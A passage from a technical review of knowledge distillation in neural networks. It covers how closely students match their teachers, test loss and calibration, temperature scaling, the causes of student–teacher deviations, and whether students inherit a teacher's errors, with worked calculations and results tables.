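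With three teachers, Mason-Williams and colleagues could also run Stanton and colleagues' control without training more models, by measuring how well one teacher's students agree with a different teacher. They don't report this comparison. It would help show how much of Nano-GPT's gain in agreement was specific to its teacher, though the students of other teachers would start from different initial weights.

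### Is distillation compression?

Two earlier workshop papers drew stronger conclusions from fewer experiments. In *Neural Network Compression*, Mason-Williams (2024) compared three ways of reducing the resources that networks need to run. Quantised and pruned networks stayed functionally similar to the originals, but distilled students were as unlike their teachers as independently trained networks were. Mason-Williams concludes that distillation is not a compression method and passes on no knowledge, and that it acts as a regulariser, which keeps a network from fitting its training data too closely.

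Later that year, Mason-Williams, Mason-Williams and Sandler (2024), in *Knowledge Distillation*, used four controls and also tried replacing the teacher with uniform and Gaussian noise. They found significant transfer in two of three architectures, but less than they expected. The noise results suggested that shared knowledge didn't adequately explain the gains in accuracy. They concluded that distillation is mainly regularisation rather than compression, with at best a small capacity to transfer knowledge.

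The larger study still describes distillation as a regulariser, but its results no longer support the claim that nothing is transferred. The teacher removed a quarter of Nano-GPT's disagreement, so it passed something on, although which of its answers the students copied is a separate question. The comparison with quantisation and pruning was also uneven, because only the students had to be trained from scratch.

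Whether distillation counts as compression depends partly on the definition. Hinton and colleagues' digit classifier qualifies if compression means getting a smaller network to perform nearly as well as a large one. But if the smaller network has to reproduce the large one's function, the ResNet-18s on TinyImageNet clearly don't qualify, since they disagreed with their teacher on half of the images whether or not they had learned from it. Pico-GPT did move closer to its teacher, but more than a fifth of its answers still differed.

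## Test loss and the effect of confidence

Researchers often report test loss alongside accuracy. Unlike accuracy, test loss depends on a model's confidence, which is the probability the model gives to its top answer. It still compares the model with the labels rather than with its teacher. Confidence also affects activation distance and Jensen-Shannon divergence, so a control can look close to the teacher, or far from it, mainly because of how confident it is.

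### Test loss and perplexity

For N test examples,

test loss = −(1/N) Σₙ ln pₙ

where pₙ is the probability the model gives to the true label of example n. An example adds 0.01 to the sum if the model gives the true label 99%, 0.69 if it gives 50%, and 4.61 if it gives 1%.

For language models, researchers usually report perplexity, which is e raised to the power of the test loss. A model that always divided its probability evenly among k tokens, including the correct one, would have a perplexity of k. Mason-Williams and colleagues' first Nano-GPT teacher had a test loss of 1.567 and therefore a perplexity of 4.8, so on average it was about as uncertain as if it were choosing among five equally likely characters out of 65. The half-width Pico-GPTs trained on the text alone had a lower perplexity of 4.4, although their accuracy was slightly below the teacher's (57.1% against 57.3%).

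The loss on a single example has no upper limit, so a few confident mistakes can dominate the average. On UrbanSound8K, the VGGish networks that Mason-Williams and colleagues trained on labels got 79.5% of the sounds right but had an average test loss of 2.81. Assigning 10% to each of the ten classes every time would have produced a lower loss, 2.30. If the right answers added almost nothing, the wrong ones must have averaged about 13.7 each, equivalent to giving the true label a probability of about one in a million. Networks trained with a weight of 0.1 on uniform targets were only slightly more accurate, at 80.8%, but their loss was 0.73.

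### Labels or teacher?

Two models can have the same test loss even if their predictions differ on every input. If a teacher assigns probabilities of 90% and 50% to the true labels of two examples, and a student assigns 50% and 90%, both have an average cross-entropy loss of 0.40.

A student whose test loss is close to the teacher's is not necessarily a close copy. The first SVHN teacher had a test loss of 0.381. The independent controls almost matched it, at 0.385, while the students at α = 0.9 had a loss of 0.293. Yet the students were closer to the teacher than the controls were on all four functional measures.

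Test loss, like accuracy, measures generalisation. The KL term of the distillation loss compares the student with its teacher, so its average over held-out data measures fidelity. For self-distilled ResNet-20s on CIFAR-100, Stanton and colleagues measured an average KL divergence of 0.84 from the teacher on test images.

A "validation loss" in a training log could be either quantity, or the weighted sum of both that the student trains on. It could also be the cross-entropy with the teacher's probabilities, which isn't zero even for a perfect copy. In the BMW example, a perfect copy of the teacher would have a KL divergence of 0 but a cross-entropy of 0.226.

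### SVHN: the same accuracy, seven times the loss

Test loss can rise sharply while accuracy barely changes. The uniform-target controls on SVHN learned from the labels and from equal probabilities for all ten digits. As the weight α on the uniform targets rose from 0.1 to 0.5 to 0.9, their test loss rose from 0.236 to 0.692 to 1.698, but their accuracy stayed between 0.955 and 0.957.

A short calculation, which does not appear in Mason-Williams and colleagues' paper, explains most of the increase:

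1. The controls in effect train on the mixed target of label smoothing, which for K classes gives 1 − α + α/K to the labelled class and α/K to each of the others.
2. Cross-entropy is lowest when the output equals the target, so the mixed target is also the best possible output on a training image.
3. For α = 0.9 and K = 10, the labelled class gets 0.1 + 0.09 = 0.19, and each of the other nine gets 0.09.
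4. A network that does this on a test image and picks the right class has a loss of −ln 0.19, or about 1.66.

The same output also determines the activation distance from a teacher that gives 100% to the correct class. The two models differ by α(1 − 1/K) on that class and by α/K on each of the others. Squaring and adding these differences gives

activation distance = α √(1 − 1/K)

which is 0.854 for α = 0.9 and K = 10.

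The table compares both predictions with the measured values. The adjusted predictions also allow for mistakes. For the loss, they assume the control gives the true label a probability of α/K on the share of images it got wrong. For the distance, they assume the control and teacher favour different classes on the share of images where they disagreed.

| | α = 0.1 | α = 0.5 | α = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
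| Test loss, measured | 0.236 | 0.692 | 1.698 |
| Predicted, no mistakes | 0.094 | 0.598 | 1.661 |
| Predicted, adjusted | 0.288 | 0.701 | 1.694 |
| Activation distance, measured | 0.144 | 0.493 | 0.849 |
| Predicted, no disagreements | 0.095 | 0.474 | 0.854 |
| Predicted, adjusted | 0.147 | 0.502 | 0.859 |

The adjusted predictions are close except for the loss at α = 0.1. The real networks had a lower loss than predicted there, probably because they were less confident on the images they got wrong.

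Low confidence alone thus accounts for about two-thirds of this control's activation distance at α = 0.1 and nearly all of it at the higher weights. Jensen-Shannon divergence behaves similarly. At α = 0.9, the calculation without disagreements gives 0.432, close to the measured value of 0.431.

Beating the uniform-target control on a measure that uses probabilities is weak evidence that a student learned from its teacher. At α = 0.9, the SVHN students had an activation distance of 0.059 from the teacher, compared with 0.849 for the uniform-target control. But the independent controls, which never saw the teacher's outputs either, had a distance of 0.063. Almost any accurate network that is as confident as the teacher would have beaten the uniform-target control by a wide margin.

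The distance formula works on SVHN because the teacher is nearly always right and very confident. On TinyImageNet, the formula predicts a distance of 0.898 at α = 0.9, but the measured distance was 0.791. The teacher there was much less accurate and probably less confident.

### ImageNet: more accurate, with a higher loss

Mason-Williams and colleagues used a pretrained ResNet-50 from the software library PyTorch as their ImageNet teacher, and trained the ResNet-18s for 56 passes through the data. The best students were more accurate than ResNet-18s trained on the labels alone, but their test loss was much higher.

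| | Accuracy | Test loss | Prediction disagreement | Activation distance | Jensen-Shannon |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Labels alone | 0.680 | 1.307 | 0.264 | 0.420 | 0.260 |
| Distilled, α = 0.1 | 0.687 | 1.342 | 0.256 | 0.365 | 0.221 |
| Distilled, α = 0.5 | 0.700 | 1.608 | 0.239 | 0.260 | 0.136 |
| Distilled, α = 0.9 | 0.703 | 1.833 | 0.235 | 0.226 | 0.106 |
| Uniform targets, α = 0.1 | 0.684 | 1.657 | 0.259 | 0.268 | 0.136 |
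| Uniform targets, α = 0.5 | 0.670 | 2.548 | 0.274 | 0.259 | 0.099 |
| Uniform targets, α = 0.9 | 0.642 | 4.060 | 0.308 | 0.376 | 0.173 |

At α = 0.5, the uniform-target control was as close to the teacher as the student was by activation distance (0.259 for the control, 0.260 for the student), and closer by Jensen-Shannon divergence. But the control had learned nothing from the teacher, and its top answer differed from the teacher's more often than the student's did (27.4% of images against 23.9%). The same thing happened when both were trained at a temperature of 2, where the activation distance was 0.247 for the control and 0.251 for the student.

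An unconfident teacher would explain both the higher loss and the close match with the control, and PyTorch's training recipe probably made this teacher unconfident. Mason-Williams and colleagues give the teacher's accuracy as 80.858%. This exactly matches the newer of the two sets of weights on the documentation page for PyTorch's *resnet50*; the older set has an accuracy of 76.13%. PyTorch's *How to Train State-Of-The-Art Models Using TorchVision’s Latest Primitives* (2021) describes the recipe for the newer weights, which includes label smoothing of 0.1. The teacher was therefore trained with the same kind of smoothing as the uniform-target control at α = 0.1.

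The recipe also includes Mixup, which blends two training images, and CutMix, which pastes part of one image into another. Both divide the target between the two images' labels, so they too discourage the network from giving nearly all its probability to one class. A user on PyTorch's forum reports in *Significant Differences in the Confidence scores across IMAGENET1K_V1 and IMAGENET1K_V2 ResNet50* that the older weights gave the top class 99.8% on a sample image and the newer ones 58.4%. One image is weak evidence, but the difference is in the expected direction.

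Suppose this teacher gives the correct class 50% on a typical training image. The table shows the probability that each model's combined training target then gives to that class:

| | α = 0.1 | α = 0.5 | α = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distilled student | 95% | 75% | 55% |
| Uniform-target control | 90% | 50% | 10% |

The student's target approaches the teacher's 50% from above as α rises, so the student's distance from the teacher should keep falling. The control's target reaches 50% at α = 0.5 and then drops far below it, so the control's distance should fall and then rise. The measured distances followed both patterns. On SVHN, where the teacher is very confident, the control's distance only rose.

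A student that copies an unconfident teacher gives less probability to its own correct answers, which raises its test loss even as its accuracy improves. Choosing between these ResNet-18s by test loss would have favored the ones trained without distillation, which were the furthest from the teacher by both activation distance and Jensen-Shannon divergence.

### Calibration

A model is calibrated if its confidence matches how often it is right. For example, predictions made with 80% confidence should be correct about 80% of the time (Hekler, Kuhn and Buettner, 2025, *Beyond Overconfidence*). An overconfident model is right less often than its confidence implies, and an underconfident one is right more often.

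The usual summary of calibration is the expected calibration error. To compute it, one sorts the predictions into bins by confidence, finds the gap between accuracy and average confidence in each bin, and averages the gaps, weighting each bin by its number of predictions (*Towards Trustworthy Predictions from Deep Neural Networks with Fast Adversarial Calibration*, 2020). Suppose a model makes 60 predictions with 90% confidence and gets 48 right, and 40 predictions with 60% confidence and gets 26 right. The accuracies are 80% and 65%, so the gaps are 0.10 and 0.05, and the expected calibration error is 0.6 × 0.10 + 0.4 × 0.05 = 0.08.

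A model can be well calibrated without being useful or resembling its teacher. For example, if ten classes are equally common, a model that assigns each class a probability of 10% on every input is perfectly calibrated.

Calibration error is one of two parts of the test loss, as Berta, Holzmüller and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Early Stopping*, set out. Take all the inputs on which a model gives the same probabilities s, and let c be the shares of those inputs that actually belong to each class. Then

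test loss = average of KL(c ‖ s) + average of H(c)

The first term is a calibration error measured with KL divergence. The second is the refinement error, where H(c) = −Σᵢ cᵢ ln cᵢ is the entropy of c. The refinement error is the loss that would remain if the model replaced every output s with the true shares c, so it depends on how well the model separates the classes, not on its confidence.

The split between refinement error and calibration error is easy to calculate for the idealised SVHN control at α = 0.9. On every image, the control gives its top class a probability of 0.19 and each other class 0.09, and its top class is correct on 95.5% of images. If its errors are spread evenly over the other nine classes, c is 0.955 for the top class and 0.005 for each of the others. The refinement error is then 0.28 and the calibration error 1.41, so underconfidence accounts for five-sixths of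 the predicted loss of 1.69.

### Does a closer copy have better calibration?

When Stanton and colleagues distilled ensembles, they found that the student with the highest fidelity was always the best calibrated, though not always the most accurate.

One experiment trained teachers on the first half of the CIFAR-100 training images, then trained students on the teachers' outputs for either the first or the second half. Students that learned from the first half were more accurate but had worse calibration and lower fidelity than those that learned from the second. This may be because teachers are unusually certain about images they trained on. Their outputs for new images are probably a better guide to how confident they will be on the test set.

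This connection probably depends on the teacher being well calibrated. On ImageNet, the students came closer to their teacher as α increased, but their test loss rose along with their accuracy, which suggests that they also became more underconfident.

Many student language models train on one sampled response per prompt and never see the teacher's probabilities. According to *How Is Uncertainty Propagated in Knowledge Distillation?*, this makes a student's responses vary less than the teacher's. Such a student can be as accurate as its teacher but less likely to give a different response when asked again.

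### Rescaling confidence before comparing

Temperature scaling removes much of a model's miscalibration by dividing all its logits by one number, chosen after training. To apply it to a comparison between student and teacher, one would:

1. Set aside labelled examples that neither model trained on and that are not in the test set.
2. For each model separately, find the temperature that gives the lowest loss on these examples.
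3. Divide each model's test logits by its own temperature, apply the softmax, and recalculate the distances.
4. Do the same for every control.

Temperature scaling never changes the order of the classes, so it affects only test loss and other measures based on probabilities. Berta and colleagues note that it is unlikely to overfit because it has only one parameter, and they use the loss after scaling to estimate the refinement error.

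For the idealised SVHN control, the best temperature is about 0.14. It raises the top class's probability from 0.19 to 0.955 and lowers each other class's from 0.09 to 0.005. On images where the control agrees with a fully confident teacher, this reduces the activation distance between them from 0.854 to 0.047. If students are still closer to the teacher than such a control after rescaling, overall confidence alone can't explain the difference.

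Rescaling can reverse comparisons between real networks too. Hekler and colleagues measured calibration on ImageNet and found that older networks tended to be overconfident, while more recent ones such as ConvNeXt were underconfident. ConvNeXt had a calibration error of 0.094, compared with 0.038 for an older Vision Transformer. After temperature scaling, ConvNeXt's error was 0.016 and the Vision Transformer's was 0.021.

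One can also choose the student's temperature without labels, by minimising the student's KL divergence from the unscaled teacher. The minimum divergence shows how close the student could come to the teacher if one corrected only the student's overall confidence. Calibrating both models to the labels also corrects the teacher's miscalibration.

The unscaled distances are still worth reporting. If a company uses the teacher's confidence to decide which cases to send to a person, a student with different confidence will send different cases, even if a single temperature could correct the difference. A single temperature also can't correct a student that is too confident about some classes and not confident enough about others.

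A temperature that works on ordinary test data may not work on other data. Hekler and colleagues fitted temperatures on ordinary ImageNet images and tested the networks on images with added noise, blur and other corruptions, at five levels of severity. Temperature scaling increased the calibration error of EVA, another recent network, by 0.018 and 0.034 at the two highest levels. Comparing a student with its teacher on such images would therefore require either fitting the temperatures on similar images or using the unscaled outputs.

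## Why students depart from their teachers, and whether it costs accuracy

Differences in overall confidence can't explain why a student gives different top answers from its teacher. Stanton and colleagues looked for the cause, starting with a case where distillation works almost perfectly. Their teacher was LeNet-5, a small early image network, which they trained on only 200 MNIST digits so that it would make mistakes. It reached a test accuracy of 84% to 86%. A student with the same architecture then learned from the teacher's outputs on all 60,000 MNIST training images and up to 698,000 more from EMNIST, a larger collection of handwritten characters. With enough images, the student gave the teacher's answer on more than 99% of the test images, so it must have copied nearly all the teacher's mistakes.

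The same approach fell well short of a close match with ResNet-56, a 56-layer image network, on CIFAR-100. Even with 50,000 synthetic images added to the training data, a student with the same architecture as its teacher agreed with it on fewer than 80% of the test images. A student might fail to match its teacher because it is too small, because it learns from too few images or the wrong ones, or because training doesn't find a close match that exists.

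### Too little capacity

A lack of capacity can't explain the gap between student and teacher in self-distillation, but it might when the teacher is an ensemble, because one network may be unable to represent the average of several. Stanton and colleagues therefore tried deeper students with ensemble teachers. The extra depth raised test agreement by at most about 3 percentage points, and going from 56 to 110 layers improved accuracy but not agreement.

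Larger ensembles were also easier to copy. The student's agreement with its teacher kept rising as the teacher grew to 12 networks, even though 12 networks should be harder for a single student to represent than three. Stanton and colleagues suggest that this is because averaging more networks smooths the probabilities of unlikely classes. Capacity may still matter for students far smaller than any of these.

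### Too little data, or the wrong data

Two networks can agree on every training image and still differ elsewhere, because the training images don't determine what a network does with new ones. Training on more varied images should reduce this disagreement. Stanton and colleagues tested this with an ensemble of five ResNet-56s as the teacher. With ordinary crops and flips at a temperature of 4, the student agreed with the teacher on 84.5% of test images. The best method, Mixup at the same temperature, raised agreement to only about 86%. Training on random noise or photographs of house numbers reduced agreement.

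Images that the teacher hasn't trained on also help, as the experiment with the two halves of the CIFAR-100 training set showed. Students that learned from both halves did best overall, but agreement with the teacher still peaked at around 85%.

In *Revisiting Knowledge Distillation*, Lanzillotta, Sarnthein and colleagues (2025) used much more data, drawn from a synthetic version of CIFAR-10 with about six million images. They trained teachers on 60,000 images and gave students up to 20 times as many. Students agreed with their teachers more on training images than on test images, and this gap roughly halved each time the data quadrupled. But agreement on both sets levelled off below 100%, even when the student was larger than the teacher. Lanzillotta and colleagues warn that they didn't tune the training settings for these networks. If the pattern holds, a shortage of data explains why students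 match their teachers less well on new images than on training images, but not why they fail to match them fully on either.

### Failed optimisation

Stanton and colleagues also checked whether students match their teachers on the images they train on. The ResNet-56 students matched them almost perfectly with crops and flips. Agreement fell to 95% with 50,000 synthetic images, to between 80% and 90% with rotations, vertical flips or colour changes, and to 60% in self-distillation with all three combined. Yet the combined changes led to better agreement on test images than some methods that produced higher agreement on training images.

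Almost perfect agreement on the training set can also be weak evidence that a student has learned to imitate its teacher. A ResNet-56 teacher gets nearly every CIFAR-100 training image right, so a student that had learned only the labels would agree with it just as well. A smaller ResNet-20 teacher can't fit all the training images, so a student has to copy some of its mistakes to match it.

Stanton and colleagues examined self-distillation more closely using ResNet-20. They replaced its batch normalisation layers because these store running statistics, which can make two networks with identical weights give different answers. After 300 passes through the data, the student agreed with its teacher on 78.95% of the training images. After 5,000 passes, far more than usual, agreement was only 83.3%. Switching to Adam, another common training algorithm, lowered agreement. Test agreement for ResNet-20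 students was about 77%, so most of the mismatch was already present on the training data.

They then gave the student a head start by mixing the teacher's final weights with random ones:

starting weights = m · (teacher's final weights) + (1 − m) · (random weights)

The student starts from scratch at m = 0 and as a copy of the teacher at m = 1. Students with m up to 0.25 still matched the teacher poorly after training. At m = 0.375, the training loss fell to its lowest possible value and agreement with the teacher jumped to nearly 100%.

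One can picture the loss as a landscape with many valleys, where training moves the student downhill from its starting point. The student with m = 0.375 started close enough to reach the teacher's valley, while the others settled in different valleys with higher loss. Starting from the teacher's initial weights didn't improve agreement, so those weights evidently aren't close enough.

This is convincing evidence that a perfect match existed and ordinary training missed it. It isn't a practical remedy, because anyone with the teacher's final weights and the same architecture can copy the weights. The ResNet-56 students trained with crops and flips matched nearly all the teacher's answers on the training images but far fewer on the test images, so failed optimisation doesn't explain why they differed from the teacher. The training images must have left too much undetermined about how to answer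 on other images.

### A pattern in the departures

Nagarajan, Menon and colleagues (2023), in *On student-teacher deviations in distillation*, found that students systematically exaggerated their teachers' confidence levels in most of more than 20 settings. For each input, they compared the probabilities that teacher and student gave to the teacher's top class. On image tasks, the student was often even less confident than the teacher when the teacher was unsure. In most language tasks, the student was often even more confident when the teacher was already confident. Students also exaggerated their teachers' confidence levels in self-distillation.

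Their explanation starts from linear regression. Gradient descent, the usual way of training a network, learns strong patterns in the data before weak ones. If a pattern has strength λ (technically, an eigenvalue of the data), training for a duration d learns this share of it:

share learned = 1 − e^(−λd)

A teacher that stops after duration d₁ passes on only what it has learned. A student that then trains for duration d₂ learns a share of that share:

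share learned by the student = (1 − e^(−λd₁)) · (1 − e^(−λd₂))

Suppose one pattern has strength 1 and another has strength 0.1, and the teacher and student each train for a duration of 3. The teacher learns 95% of the strong pattern and 26% of the weak one, while the student learns 90% and 7%. Undertraining alone doesn't explain the student's results, because a model that learned from the labels and stopped at 90% of the strong pattern would have learned 21% of the weak one, three times as much as the student.

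Neglecting weak patterns can be an advantage, because wrong labels don't fit with the rest of the data and so tend to show up as weak patterns. When Nagarajan and colleagues deliberately mislabelled some CIFAR-100 training images, a self-distilled ResNet-56 beat its teacher by 3%. The teacher had fitted the wrong labels poorly, and the student fitted them even less well.

Some weak patterns are useful, though, and a teacher that hasn't learned them can make its student less accurate. Nagarajan and colleagues trained one ResNet-56 to fit all its training labels and another to fit only half of them. Distillation helped the first one's student and hurt the second one's. They think a poorly fitted teacher is also why self-distillation lowers the accuracy of ResNet-18 on ImageNet, where the teacher gets only 78% of its training images right. Self-distillation can also help on ImageNet, where Stanton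 and colleagues' ResNet-50s gained half a point.

The proof covers only linear regression. Nagarajan and colleagues observed the same preference for strong patterns in small neural networks, but they inferred it from the students' confidence and accuracy in larger networks.

### When a perfect copy would be less accurate

A self-distilled student that beats its teacher must have corrected more of the teacher's errors than it introduced new ones. But if the teacher is much better than the student could become by itself, the student has more to gain from copying it.

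Stanton and colleagues' results for single-network and ensemble teachers show when departing from the teacher raises or lowers a student's accuracy. The students are single ResNet-50s on ImageNet and single recurrent networks that classify film reviews as positive or negative. The last column is the teacher's accuracy minus the student's, which is how much accuracy the student would have gained or lost by copying its teacher perfectly.

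| | Teacher accuracy | Student accuracy | Agreement | Change if the copy were perfect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, one network | 74.8% | 75.3% | 85.5% | −0.5 |
| ImageNet, three networks | 76.4% | 75.5% | 87.8% | +0.9 |
| ImageNet, five networks | 76.7% | 75.6% | 88.4% | +1.1 |
| Film reviews, one network | 79.4% | 80.4% | 86.5% | −1.0 |
| Film reviews, three networks | 81.8% | 81.1% | 89.8% | +0.7 |
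| Film reviews, five networks | 82.2% | 81.2% | 90.8% | +1.0 |

The synthetic CIFAR-100 images had a similar effect. Adding more of them raised a ResNet-56 student's agreement with its teacher, whether the teacher was a single network or an ensemble of three. The student's accuracy fell with the single teacher and rose slightly with the ensemble.

Even with an ensemble, better agreement may improve student accuracy only slightly. Between the first and third rows of the table, agreement rises by 2.9 points and student accuracy by only 0.3. On CIFAR-100, student accuracy hardly improved as the ensemble grew beyond four networks, although teacher accuracy and agreement kept rising.

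A teacher can also be useful without being worth copying exactly. In *How Far Can Foundation Models Be Distilled for Efficient Jet Tagging?*, Agarwal, Khare and Kumar (2026) trained networks to recognise particle sprays from top quarks in a collider. They distilled six teachers into five kinds of student, and all 30 distilled students did better than the same kinds of student trained without a teacher. Stronger teachers helped more. With the threshold set to keep half the top-quark sprays, the students' ability to reject other sprays improved by an average of 9% with the weakest teacher and 40% with the strongest.

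But the weakest teacher also improved two kinds of student that were already better than it was, and all five of its students ended up outperforming it. The students had learned from the true labels as well as from the teacher, with a teacher weight of 0.7. Agarwal and colleagues also credit the regularising effect of the teacher's probabilities, which they compare to label smoothing.

### Small data sets

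A teacher has the largest lead over its student when the student has little data. Lanzillotta and colleagues trained pairs of identical students on the same fraction of the teacher's training data. One student in each pair learned from the labels and the other from the teacher's outputs. These are the accuracies for ResNet-18 on CIFAR-100:

| Share of the training data | Labels | Teacher's outputs |
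|---|---|---|
| 2% | 12.4% | 22.2% |
| 10% | 35.4% | 60.8% |
| 20% | 53.2% | 69.9% |
| 40% | 65.7% | 74.4% |
| 100% | 74.4% | 76.5% |

Students trained with a teacher on 40% of the images did as well as students trained without one on all of them. Lanzillotta and colleagues also measured how much more often the distilled student agreed with the teacher than the label-trained student did. This extra agreement correlated strongly with the gain in accuracy, although no student matched its teacher completely. They conclude that moving closer to the teacher may drive the gain on small data sets.

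Some of that correlation arises because a student's accuracy limits how often it can agree with the teacher. The teacher was probably about 74% accurate, like the student trained on labels with all the data. A student with 35.4% accuracy can agree with such a teacher on at most 61% of the images, while one with 60.8% can agree on up to 86%. Anything that made the students more accurate would therefore tend to raise agreement too. Normalising for accuracy would show how much of the correlation remains. The teacher's information was still essential, because label smoothing never added more than 0.6 points on CIFAR-100.

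In the experiments where students had more data than their teacher, those that learned from labels eventually overtook the distilled ones, whose accuracy levelled off slightly above the teacher's. At that point, imitating the teacher gives lower accuracy than learning from labels, because the labels contain information that the teacher never learned.

### Reasoning in language models

In language-model reasoning, the link between fidelity and performance looks much weaker. In *On the Generalization vs Fidelity Paradox in Knowledge Distillation*, Ramesh, Sengupta and Chakraborty (2025) distilled Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3 models into smaller models from the same families, with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters. They measured agreement as the share of problems on which student and teacher gave the same final answer.

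On six sets of mathematics problems, the rank correlation between agreement and student performance ranged from −0.63 to −0.09. It was statistically significant only for MultiArith (−0.63) and SVAMP (−0.37), both collections of arithmetic word problems. On eight tests of common sense, it ranged from −0.32 to 0.21 and was never significant.

The negative values probably have a cause other than harm from copying. "Performance" here seems to mean the improvement due to distillation, not the final score. Ramesh and colleagues report that this improvement falls as students get larger, while the final scores in mathematics rise.

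Small students tend to gain the most because they start with the lowest accuracy, and for the same reason they may agree with the teacher least. On MultiArith, the smallest Qwen student gained 10 to 15 points from the 14-billion-parameter teacher and agreed with it on 84.7% of the problems. The largest student gained at most 0.3 points, but it and the teacher were each right on at least 96% of the problems, so they must have agreed on about 93% or more. This pattern would produce a negative correlation between gain and agreement even if closer copying helped students at every size.

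Distillation did bring students closer to their teachers. Beforehand, the smallest Qwen model agreed with the same teacher on only 73.7% of the MultiArith problems. The teacher's outputs also mattered. When Ramesh and colleagues added heavy random noise to a three-billion-parameter teacher's logits, its smallest student's average mathematics score fell from 55.9% to 5.9%.

They also compared the students' written reasoning with the teachers', using BLEU, a score based on how many short word sequences two texts share. In mathematics, the correlation between BLEU scores and performance ranged from −0.25 to 0.01, and none of the values was significant. In one example, a student followed the teacher's steps closely but calculated 28 × 4 as 56. In another, a student took completely different steps and got the right answer.

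These results are consistent with those for small data sets. Lanzillotta and colleagues varied the amount of data, so some of their students were far behind the teacher and had a lot to gain by matching it more closely. Ramesh and colleagues pooled students of different sizes, families and distillation methods, which makes it hard to isolate the effect of copying.

### How far a model moves, and in which direction

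Nikolić, Hadi Zadeh and colleagues (2026), in *Displacement Is Not Direction*, examined the same question for quantised language models. They measured the KL divergence of 28 published quantised versions of Qwen3.6-35B-A3B from the original on encyclopedia text, and averaged each version's scores on tests of coding, mathematics, tool use and following instructions. Across all 28, versions with higher KL divergence tended to score lower, with a rank correlation of −0.72. Among the 17 closest to the original, the correlation was 0.00.

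A second model, Devstral-Small-2-24B, gave similar results. The correlation was −0.86 across 41 versions, but among the 16 closest it was only −0.24, which was not significant. Prediction agreement was no better than KL divergence at ranking the closest versions of either model.

Nikolić and colleagues explain this by separating how many answers changed from how many of those changes were improvements. Among the 17 closest Qwen versions, KL divergence correlated strongly with the number of test answers that changed between right and wrong (0.94), but only weakly with the share of those changes that were improvements (−0.14). In badly damaged models, most changes are for the worse, so KL divergence does predict lower scores there.

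KL divergence was no more useful for choosing between models on individual problems. On programming problems that only one of two quantised models solved, picking the model with the lower KL divergence was right only 42% to 49% of the time.

The 95% confidence interval for the correlation of 0.00 runs from −0.53 to 0.54, so a moderate relationship in either direction remains possible. Nikolić and colleagues also set the boundary of the closest group at a point where the correlation was not significant, so the result partly follows from how they chose the group. When they instead selected versions that kept at least 99% of the original's average score, the correlations were −0.07 for Qwen and −0.23 for Devstral. This check is useful, but restricting the comparison to models with similar scores itself weakens any correlation.

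They also have a commercial interest in the question, because they are affiliated with ByteShape, the company that made the highest-scoring Qwen version. That version had about six times the KL divergence of the closest one.

### What carries over to students

The reasoning applies to students as well as quantised models. A measure that compares only a student and its teacher doesn't use the true labels, so it can't distinguish a corrected mistake from a new one. If two students have about the same accuracy as their teacher, the one with the lower KL divergence isn't necessarily better.

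The correlations may not carry over to distilled students. Compression changes a model's weights without using the correct answers, whereas a student often learns from the true labels as well as from its teacher, so it may correct errors more often than a quantised model does. Many students are also much less accurate than their teachers, and copying the teacher more closely could still improve them a lot, as it seems to have done on small data sets.

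The nearest equivalent for students is a small study, *Student Capacity Moderates Knowledge Distillation Effectiveness* (Yaşar, 2026), which distilled ResNets on CIFAR-10. It used four teacher-student pairs and two methods, one matching the teacher's outputs and the other its hidden activations. Across all eight combinations, agreement with the teacher stayed between 95.3% and 95.5%, while distillation changed accuracy by −0.08 to +0.21 points. It was therefore not possible to tell from agreement which students had gained accuracy.

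KL divergence tracked accuracy somewhat better. In every pair, the student trained to match hidden activations was closer to the teacher's ordinary probabilities (at T = 1) and also more accurate, by 0.04 to 0.2 points. But only two of the eight gains over ordinary training were statistically significant, and neither remained significant after Yaşar corrected for the number of tests.

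## Agreement on the teacher's right and wrong answers

Agreement with the teacher counts a shared mistake the same as a shared right answer. With labels, one can separate the two by measuring agreement separately on the test inputs the teacher got right and those it got wrong. Mason-Williams and colleagues did this and concluded that distillation passes on a teacher's errors disproportionately. They regard this as a safety concern, because a student could inherit faults that its accuracy doesn't reveal.

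With a for the teacher's accuracy, the two parts combine as follows:

agreement = a × (agreement on right answers) + (1 − a) × (agreement on wrong answers)

Suppose a teacher gets 90 of 100 inputs right. A control gives the teacher's answer on 84 of those 90 and on 3 of the other 10. It then agrees with the teacher on 93.3% of the inputs the teacher gets right, 30% of the inputs the teacher gets wrong, and 87% overall.

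Models can often agree on wrong answers even if they never learned from each other. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) compares pairs of language models on questions that both got wrong. In the data from HELM, a collection of benchmarks, each question had three wrong options, so random wrong answers would match a third of the time, but the average pair matched 60% of the time. One pair, from Google and the company Writer, gave the same answer on 99.9% of the questions they both got wrong, although the two models have no publicly stated connection.

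Mason-Williams and colleagues therefore subtract a control's agreement with the teacher from the student's, separately for the teacher's right and wrong answers. They call it "negative asymmetric transfer" when the student is closer to the teacher than the controls are and its gain in agreement is larger on the wrong answers.

### Larger gains on wrong answers

The table gives the largest gains for students of the first Nano-GPT teacher, in percentage points.

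| | Right answers | Wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| Nano-GPT, self-distilled | just over 2 | 10 |
| Pico-GPT, T = 1 | 1.85 | 6.32 |
| Pico-GPT, T = 2 | 0.85 | 3.80 |
| Pico-GPT, T = 4 | 0.11 | 2.20 |

Raising the temperature reduced both gains for Pico-GPT, but the gain on right answers shrank faster.

For ResNet-50 on TinyImageNet at a teacher weight of 0.9, distillation raised agreement on the teacher's wrong answers by about 0.2 points with ordinary training and about 12 points with augmented images. With augmented images, the overall results imply a gain of about 2.6 points on the teacher's right answers. The augmented teacher got 63.9% of the test images right, and distillation lowered disagreement by 0.060, from the independent control's 0.196. The 12-point gain on the 36.1% of images the teacher got wrong accounts for 0.043 of this, and the remaining 0.017 comes from the images it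 got right.

The pattern was weak or absent where distillation had little effect. The ordinary ResNet-50s showed no clear difference between the teacher's right and wrong answers. For VGG19 networks on the same images, the difference was less than half a point in favour of the right answers, with large standard errors.

The choice of control also affects the gains. Mason-Williams and colleagues subtract the best control's agreement, and they seem to pick the best control separately for the teacher's right and wrong answers. On UrbanSound8K, one candidate was a uniform-target control that got only 58.5% of the sounds right and disagreed with the teacher on 38.7% of them. It was very unlikely to be the best control on the teacher's right answers, but including it made the asymmetry look smaller, so it must have agreed unusually often with the teacher's errors. They show the results with and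 without it.

This choice makes no visible difference for Pico-GPT at T = 1, where the two gains combine to 0.038, the same as the overall drop in disagreement from the independent control. For Nano-GPT, the gains combine to about 0.054 but the overall drop is 0.064, so its gains against the independent control alone must have been somewhat larger than those in the table.

### Wider students and matched activations

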